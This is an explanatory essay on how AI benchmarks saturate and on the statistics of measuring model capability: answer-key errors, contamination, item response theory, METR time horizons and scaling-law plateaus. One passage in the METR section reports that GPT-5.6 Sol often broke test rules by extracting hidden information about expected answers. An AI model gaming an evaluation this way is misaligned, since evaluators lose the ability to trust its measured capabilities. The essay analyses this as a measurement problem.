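Tests for systems above expert level are hard to grade accurately because experts usually write the answer key. Suppose the experts get 5% of the answers wrong, and their mistakes are independent of the system's. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, it is right in only about 17% of its disagreements with the key. If it is wrong 1% of the time, it is right in about 83% of them. As the system improves, a disagreement becomes more likely to come from an error in the key than from an error by the system, but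 the grading software still marks the system wrong.

Wrong answer keys initially lowered a model's score on *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and the answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 right. Its score was lower in the first round of marking, but when Chandra and colleagues took the additional answers marked wrong back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right every time. On a test of 50 problems, each mistake in the key lowers the score of a model that answered correctly by 2 percentage points.

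The recheck worked because there were few disagreements and the people who wrote the problems were available to look again. It could not have caught a mistake that Astra and a specialist both made. Such shared mistakes are a real possibility because some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the answer key was not fully independent of the models it was used to grade.

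A weaker system can even profit from sharing the experts' mistakes. Let m be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which a system gives the key's wrong answer, and let a now be its accuracy on the other questions. Then

observed score = a × (1 − e) + m × e

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a system that is 97% accurate and never repeats the experts' mistakes scores 92.15%, while one that is 95% accurate but repeats 40% of those mistakes scores 92.25%. Wrong keys can therefore reverse the order of two systems, which a cap at 100% can't do. Measuring the answer instead of asking an expert for it avoids some of these problems but introduces measurement error, as with the experimentally determined protein structures discussed later.

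### When the key is an opinion

Some questions have no right answer apart from what people think, such as whether a comment is offensive or which emotion it expresses. If 70% of qualified judges would say "angry" and the answer key uses the verdict of one judge picked at random, the best strategy is to answer "angry", which will be right 70% of the time. Across a test of such questions, the highest expected score is the average share of judges who choose the most common answer. Using the majority vote of many judges as the key raises this ceiling, but where judges split almost evenly between two answers, the best strategy is still right only about half the time.

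*GoEmotions* is a widely used set of online comments labelled by emotion. According to *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), at least about a third of the error on it is irreducible, meaning that no system could eliminate it. The estimate depends heavily on the method. The best model listed on one version of the task is wrong 38% of the time. By a conservative method, 39% of that error is irreducible. By a less conservative one, all of it is, which would mean the model is already at the ceiling. Having more people label each comment would narrow this range.

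A test like this can't show that a system has better judgement than the experts. At most, a system can predict their verdicts better than one expert predicts another's, so a flat score near the limit of their agreement doesn't show whether the system's judgement is still improving.

### Sampling error

A score is also partly luck. If a system would get a share p of all possible questions right, its score on a random sample of n questions has a standard error of

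√(p × (1 − p) / n)

On a 200-question test, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it is compatible with a true accuracy from roughly 92% to 98%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

All models on a leaderboard usually face the same questions, so part of this luck is the same for all of them. A comparison of two models depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose one model solves four of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions that the other misses, and misses three that the other solves. The gap between them is half a point, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is half of that gap, so it is almost no evidence of which model is better.

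Giving both models the same questions helps even more when some answer keys are wrong. If two models with true accuracies of 99% and 99.9% each answered a separate random sample of questions with no wrong keys, the gap between their scores would reach two standard errors at about 540 questions each. With 5% of the keys wrong, it would take about 5,700 questions each. If both models answer the same questions, the number drops to about 570, because both models lose the same marks to wrong keys.

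Record scores are also biased upward. If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 95% and their scores vary independently, the best of them will score about 97.6% on average on a 200-question test. A record set by luck can then go unbeaten for months while better models come out.

The *TheoPhysEval* scores are uncertain for all these reasons. Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, which gives a usual 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 99.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of those 49, so the two models differ on three problems. If two equally good models differed on three problems, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once under each condition, and they warn readers about this.

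The formula assumes that questions are independent, and they may not be. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 21 of the 50 problems with web access and 26 without it, mainly because one early sign error spoiled several answers in a group of linked problems. Linked questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Memorised answers

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It raises scores, while wrong answer keys lower them, so the two can partly cancel out and leave a plausible score.

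Wrong keys also help detect contamination. A capable system that works out its own answers should rarely match a wrong key, so a high m suggests memorisation. Gema and colleagues noticed this in law and formal logic, where models did at least as well on MMLU's flawed questions as on its sound ones. The evidence is clearest when the wrong answer is arbitrary, because a model might make a natural mistake without having seen the key.

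OpenAI found stronger evidence in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score on the 500-task test. For one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included details of it from a later version of the software. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of the reference solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

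OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models score 80.3%, about 10 points above the 70% ceiling that this estimate seems to imply. Memorisation is one possible explanation. Another is that some of the broken tasks have tests lenient enough to pass incomplete solutions, and models can sometimes guess what an unclear task requires. Human reviewers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

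The surest protection is to use questions that nobody had answered when the model's training data ended. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from 68 mathematics problems that had no known solution in August 2026. As people or models solve them, Epoch AI can drop any problem whose solution appeared before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

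## Tests that run out of hard questions

A test with a flawless answer key still stops measuring progress once every strong system solves nearly all of its questions. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, describes how this happens. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

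This is the same logistic curve as before with one addition, the question's discrimination a. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. (Multiple-choice questions need another term for lucky guesses.)

A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Only the differences between these values affect the predictions, so whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero point and unit.

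### How much one question reveals

If a system is almost certain to solve a question, a right answer is no surprise and reveals little about its ability. Statisticians measure this with a quantity called information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question gives the most information about ability when P, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%, which happens when ability equals the question's difficulty. The standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions in the test. The table assumes that a, the discrimination parameter, is 1 and that every question has the same difficulty.

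| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information, relative to the peak | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 79% | 127 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 42% | 238 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 18% | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.7% | 3,760 |

When a system's ability is three units above a question's difficulty, the question provides 18% of the information it would provide if the two were equal. The best GPQA Diamond scores correspond to about that gap. With 198 such questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.33 units, which corresponds to a twofold difference in compute in the earlier worked example. Even if the answer key had no errors, it would be hard to use a test of that size to separate two systems when one had twice the effective compute of the other.

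Sharper questions lose their value faster. If a is 2, a question three units too easy gives only 1% of its peak information. Questions that are far too hard are equally uninformative because every system fails them.

### Writing questions above the author's level

When a test becomes too easy, people can add harder questions. This gets difficult near the limit of what any specialist can do, because an author usually has to know the answer and a reviewer has to be able to check it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that, as a result, tests become too easy faster than people can replace them. In the paper's model, a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the best AI systems, and the cost of writing one rises ever more steeply with difficulty. Good authors need deep knowledge of their field and a sense of how AI models go wrong, and few people have both.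 Ten thousand less expert authors can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because most of their questions will be too easy.

The steep rise in cost is an assumption of the model. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These professionals earned more per hour on this work than in their main jobs. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that people who can do the hardest tasks are scarce. But the top premiums were only 35% to 50%, not enough by themselves to make hard tests unaffordable. The more serious limits are how many hours each question takes and whether anyone can verify the answer.

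Some questions are much easier to write and check than to solve. A program can create a factoring problem by multiplying two large primes, and it can check a formal proof that no person could have written. Unsolved mathematics problems can also be easy to state and check. Tests made of such questions can be far too hard for the people who write them, but only in fields where a machine can check the answers.

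AI models might eventually write the tests themselves. METR recently had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Joining many tests into one index

When an old test is too easy for new models and a new test is too hard for old ones, the two tests can still be combined into one scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on the easy test, model B scores 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and model C scores 95% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is about three units above A, and C is about three units above B. C is therefore about six units above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

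To build the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many tests and fits a curve like the one above, with a difficulty and a slope for each test. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous best was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a few days later. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5 by more than GPT-5 led Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

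The index is a log-odds scale, so if the odds of success follow a power of effective compute, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. That number depends on which of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress we use. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and algorithms add a tenfold yearly gain, a rise of 14 points a year means about 9 points per tenfold increase. If algorithms add only a 2.1-fold gain, it means about 15. We can't tell from the yearly trend which estimate is right, or whether each tenfold increase does add the same number of points.

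Such an index ranks models fairly reliably. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to its own collection of results and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index across 74 models. But returns to compute also depend on the distances between models, which are much less certain.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate scale from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, mostly to measure how fast AI was getting cheaper for a given level of capability. Ten older benchmarks linked the generations of models, and six of them showed signs of possible contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.998). But under two of three ways of handling measurement error, removing them roughly halved the estimated part of the price decline that came from better models. Under the third, the effect was smaller and could have been zero.

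METR found that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025, a finding that Mowshowitz notes draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The doubled rate is evidence that progress has accelerated only if a point near 170 on the index represents about as much improvement as a point near 140.

The distances get even less certain as models approach the maximum score on the newest tests. A model that scores close to 100% on every test leaves only a handful of errors for estimating its place on the index, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. A new, harder test helps only gradually, because few models have taken it at first. In Zhu's data, two tests of economically valuable work had scores for just eleven and twelve models.

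A single number can also hide differences between kinds of ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four common benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Because the later group is so small, this is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated. If they are, the index will depend more and more on which tests Epoch AI includes.

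### Measuring difficulty in human working time

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit. METR's *time horizon* uses one that is easier to picture, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. For each model, METR fits

log-odds of success = α − β × log2(human time)

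This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Here α depends on the model's ability, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, so its base-2 logarithm is α/β.

Until this autumn, METR used a version of the test with 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals typically make about four attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about four minutes.

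The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knows the software might need much less time.

A simple model shows why this scale has no ceiling. Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step fails independently with probability ε. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−nε) when ε is small. Setting this equal to the required success rate q and taking natural logarithms gives

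n = −log(q) / ε

When q is 50%, n is 0.69/ε, which gives the 69 and 693 steps in the earlier example of the two software engineers. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish, however small the error rate already is.

Under the formula, the horizon also gets much shorter as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of less than two minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

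Real models don't fail independently at each step. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about another third. If it failed only through random slips at a constant rate, it should have solved no more than about 6% of them on all six runs. Some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length.

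The formula also underpredicts how fast horizons have grown. Fogelson and colleagues use a training estimate in which halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. If effective compute grows 41-fold a year, as in the higher estimate above, horizons should double about every 14 or 15 months, but they have been doubling about every four months. One possible reason is that newer models are better at correcting their own mistakes, which the formula ignores.

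### Where long tasks and human timings run out

METR's measure has no upper limit, but METR has a limited supply of long tasks. The longest in the 228-task set take people about 30 hours, and METR considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, although METR had recently enlarged it.

Chaining short tasks together doesn't solve this. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. METR wants tasks that don't split up so easily, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem.

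When a test has few tasks at a model's own level, a handful of results can decide the model's score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often broke the rules of the test, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

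Human timings are a second weakness. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The growth rate is more trustworthy than the level because an error that affects all tasks equally changes only the level. A potentially serious exception is that the doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

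The distances are uncertain here as well. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI models depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the curve will have another flat stretch, or a steep one, at 100 or 1,000 hours. A flat stretch would make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration.

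METR's newest update, from Kinniment and colleagues on November 20, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

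The update also found that models are weaker where the work depends on judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon from automatically graded software tasks may therefore be a poor measure of performance on work whose success is harder to define. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

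### Learning from answers that are all correct

Two models that answer every question correctly get the same score, but their working may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether these differences can predict which model is more capable. It simulated saturation with past models and existing tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, to allow the predictions to be checked against harder questions.

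The study grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all answered it correctly. The study estimated every model's "true" ability by applying item response theory to the remaining questions. The prediction methods used none of the newer models' results on those questions, only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions, including the model's reasoning and tool use.

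The best method was pairwise judging. An AI judge read two correct transcripts for the same question and guessed which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. The researchers then used pairs of older models, whose abilities they knew, to estimate k in

log-odds of preferring model A to model B = k × (ability of A − ability of B)

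Suppose k is 0.5 and the judge prefers a new model to an old one three times out of four. The log-odds are 1.1, so the new model should be about 2.2 units more capable. The final estimate combined many such comparisons.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. This means the typical error was about 0.5 units of ability rather than 1.2. But the baseline was very weak because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which is usually too low because models keep improving. Extending the trend in ability might have done much better.

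Scoring each of the same transcripts from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01, as did a method based on numerical representations of the text. Simple features such as length and the number of hedging words did a little better, at 0.86. Pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four fields, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, released in early 2025. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities the judges underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. The judges had learned the link between a model's working and its ability from older models alone, and that link did not hold for reasoning models. A method like this is therefore most likely to fail when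 a new kind of training produces a jump in capability, which is when an accurate measurement would be most useful.

One example also raises doubts about what the judges reward. Two models correctly answered a physics question from GPQA Diamond, and the judge preferred the one that derived the result over the one that recalled it. The preferred model was the stronger of the two, but its derivation contained a small mistake that the judge didn't mention. If developers started training models to impress such judges, long derivations could become a poor sign of ability.

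The method also needs older models of known ability, and this study measured those abilities using the harder questions. It could keep a test useful for another model generation or so, but evaluators would still need new tests to keep the scale anchored.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of writing questions above human level. It consists of small interactive environments, like simple video games, in which the player has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

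In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the test, a result that ARC Prize verified. The test was too hard to separate the leading models in March, and by November it was almost too easy. It may turn out to be useful for less than a year as a way to compare the best models.

Astra's 100% came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz. Changing the setup therefore raised Astra's score by almost 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models on the standard setup. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would wrongly suggest that Astra did better on the standard test.

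A better setup is a real improvement if people can use it, but it is not a return to compute. The choice of setup affects other measures too. *Messier* kept the most successful setup for each model on each benchmark, and METR chooses one for each model after testing on a small set of practice tasks. A chart of the best scores by date therefore mixes progress in the models with progress in the software around them.

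Human performance also sets the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. The score is based on how few actions a system needs to complete the levels, compared with a human baseline, and is capped. A perfect score therefore shows that a system has reached the baseline, but not how far it exceeds it.

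## Diminishing returns that are real

Scores can flatten because of faults in the test, namely capped scales, wrong answer keys and easy questions. The two remaining causes lie in the task itself. Either each further gain requires a fixed multiple of the compute already used, or no better performance is possible.

### Half the errors for 90 times the compute

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, it learns to answer questions, write code and so on, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Pretraining lowers the model's loss roughly according to a power law:

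L = A × C^(−α)

Here C is effective training compute and L is the loss that better models could still remove. Researchers find the constants A and α by training a series of models of different sizes. As explained earlier, a model's chance of writing T tokens without a mistake is about e^(−LT). Putting the power law into that formula gives

accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

The quantity A × T × C^(−α) is roughly the average number of wrong tokens per answer, and when it is small, it almost equals the error rate. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues use the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022, which gives an α of about 0.15 and a factor of about 90.

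The table starts with a model that averages one wrong token per answer.

| Training compute | Wrong tokens per answer | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 37% | |
| 90× | 0.5 | 61% | 24 |
| 8,100× | 0.25 | 78% | 17 |
| 729,000× | 0.125 | 88% | 10 |
| 66 million× | 0.063 | 94% | 6 |
| 5.9 billion× | 0.031 | 97% | 3 |

The percentage scale causes part of the slowdown in the last column, but the first column would look just as steep on any scale. Removing nine out of ten errors, which adds one "nine" of reliability, takes about three million times the compute.

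Under the earlier estimates, effective compute grows between 8.6-fold and 41-fold a year, so the error rate would halve every 15 to 25 months. If spending and hardware stayed constant and only algorithms improved, halving it would take two to six years.

As noted earlier, models have improved faster than this on long tasks, perhaps by correcting their own mistakes.

### Ord and Gwern on the same curves

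The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that such curves show remarkably poor returns, and that the usual way of drawing them hides this. One of his examples is an OpenAI chart that plots the o1 model's score in a school maths contest against compute. The score rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

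Ord's other main example is OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, whose charts have logarithmic scales on both axes. The axes are also stretched to fit the frame, so readers can't judge the returns from how steep the line looks. Using the numbers, Ord finds that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute.

That million is much larger than the 90 above because the two figures describe different losses. The 2020 law, which has an exponent of 0.05, applies to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. The Chinchilla law treats that part as a separate constant. Avoidable errors depend on the removable part, so 90 is the better guide to error rates, though it is still a very large increase in compute.

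Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every step without changing how fast that requirement grows, but this is not always true. The move from LSTMs to transformers, described earlier, helped more at large scales than at small ones, so it also slowed the growth.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that diminishing returns are not news. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's new model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. When the economist Scott Sumner discussed the report in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, Gwern replied in the comments that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start," and that developers had long since measured the diminishing returns and used them to plan their models. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on Gwern's website, suggests keeping the phrase for results worse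 than the known power laws predict.

Gwern also listed several things that could have gone wrong with Orion:

- The training run may have failed for technical reasons.
- The model may have learned to predict text less well than the power law implied.
- OpenAI may have used only about ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had jumped by about a hundredfold.
- The model may have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on tests such as GPQA.
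- It may have done better on tests without seeming more useful to people.

Only the second would mean the power law had failed. If OpenAI had used too little compute, the law would have predicted a modest improvement.

Ord is right that progress can stop even if a power law holds perfectly, because someone has to pay for the next 90-fold increase in compute. Gwern is right that a curve that flattens exactly as the law predicted is not evidence of a new limit. The two positions are compatible. Ord also accepts that poor technical returns can be good business if the value of a better model rises faster than its cost.

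### Games with known perfect play

For most tasks, nobody knows the best possible performance, so it is hard to tell whether a flat curve has reached it. Small board games are an exception because a computer can work out perfect play.

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In AlphaZero, a network learns by playing against itself and searching ahead through possible moves. Jones then compared the best networks with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, and set MoHex's Elo rating to zero.

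The best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, then leveled off at a rating of zero. It leveled off because the networks had no better moves left to find. The scale didn't cause the plateau, since Elo has no upper limit.

In Hex, each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 took about 118,000 times the compute. Curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted the curves on larger ones well, so the compute needed to reach the ceiling in Hex can be estimated in advance.

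At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, a network with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two thirds and notes that it matches a simple model in which each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute, and the highest number wins. Perhaps extra compute in Hex works like a bigger pool of strategies to pick from, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

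The same method gives lower returns in other games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero networks on Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 220 Elo points. At that rate, a network trained with twice as much compute as its opponent would have an expected score of only 59%. Neumann and Gros don't know why the gain is so much smaller than in Hex, but suggest that the games or the shapes of the networks could explain it.

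Connect Four also shows that a ceiling can arrive with little warning. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until the networks were within 10 Elo points of a perfect player, a gap that gives the perfect player an expected score of just 51.4%. Extending the line would have predicted large further gains even when almost none were left.

### Curves that flatten too early

A curve can also flatten or turn downwards well before the optimum. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that AlphaZero networks playing checkers and the African board game Oware got stronger as they got bigger, but that strength fell at the largest sizes. In Oware, networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the original networks can't have reached perfect play.

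The probable cause is the mix of positions the networks trained on. In both games, many openings lead to a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in training. The larger networks got better at those positions and worse at early ones, which matter more for winning. Without the second set of Oware networks, that peak could easily have been mistaken for the limit of the game.

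Larger games usually have no perfect player to compare with. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied two single-player video games, the shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. To get Elo ratings, they had pairs of AI players attempt the same 1,024 levels separately and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

A tenfold increase in training compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The average game score was much less predictable. In Craftax, a straight line didn't fit even the data used to draw it, partly because the game's rewards don't rise smoothly with learning.

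Zheng and colleagues fitted their Elo trend to runs of up to 10^17 operations and then tested it on larger ones. At ten times that compute, the trend's predictions were off by less than 50 points in each game, too high in one and too low in the other. At a hundred times, the players were rated about 80 points lower than predicted in both games.

The paper presents this as a successful forecast, but the last tenfold increase in compute looks worse on its own. With the network size set by the fitted law, going from 10^18 to 10^19 operations added about 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax, where the trend predicted 224. The Craftax result is a diminishing return by Gwern's definition. The game's limit is unlikely to be the cause, since the best Craftax player scored 54% on the benchmark. The trend may be starting to bend, or the training settings chosen from smaller runs may have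 been wrong for this one.

### More time to work on a problem

Extra compute can also go into using a model rather than training it. Jones found that in Hex, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search before each move. But for any given network, the gains from more search eventually levelled off.

The UK AI Security Institute has looked for similar plateaus in language models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarised their earlier work when it got too long. The table shows the average gain between the usual budget and the largest one tested. The last column shows that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

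| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |

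McFadyen and colleagues raised TerminalBench's usual budget by less than 40%, so it looks nearly flat in the fourth column. They describe it as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budget, but its gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

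HealthBench shows the clearest real plateau for this way of using compute. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and another 600-fold increase barely changed their scores. The median score was only 0.38 out of 1, so there was plenty of room to improve. The models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, or the AI grader may have missed improvements in their answers. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro are also nearly flat, but broken tasks, which OpenAI estimates make up about 30% of the benchmark, could explain some of that.

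Test limits, such as a fixed number of turns or a single allowed answer, can create false plateaus, where the curve flattens even though the model could have benefited from more compute. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised the score by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points with automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct.

The larger gain probably overstates what the models could do in ordinary use. A model told that its answer is wrong can try the next most likely one, but nobody can give that feedback when the answer is unknown. Even when they gave no feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most tests.

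The point where a curve flattens also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as their budgets grew. A test with a small fixed budget would miss part of the progress between generations. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

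### Ceilings that moved

A limit on today's models may not apply to later ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected test scores for about 7,000 versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then checked whether the limits estimated from older models also held for newer ones.

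The old boundary held well on four of the six tests, those covering science, general knowledge and some kinds of reasoning. About 98% of newer models stayed below it, give or take two points. These checks looked only one quarter ahead, but the boundaries also mostly held for another 2,400 models, some from as late as March 2026. On the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

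The contrast is even larger for models of a fixed size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on those maths problems over the whole period, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. Some of the improvement is an ordinary return to compute, because a recent model of that size has often trained on far more text than an early one.

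Post-training explains much of the difference between the two tests. Models with only pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training added little there, but they were far below it on the maths problems. A better training method may therefore be enough to end a plateau in a skill that depends on post-training, while getting past a plateau in factual knowledge is more likely to require a larger model.

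### Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026

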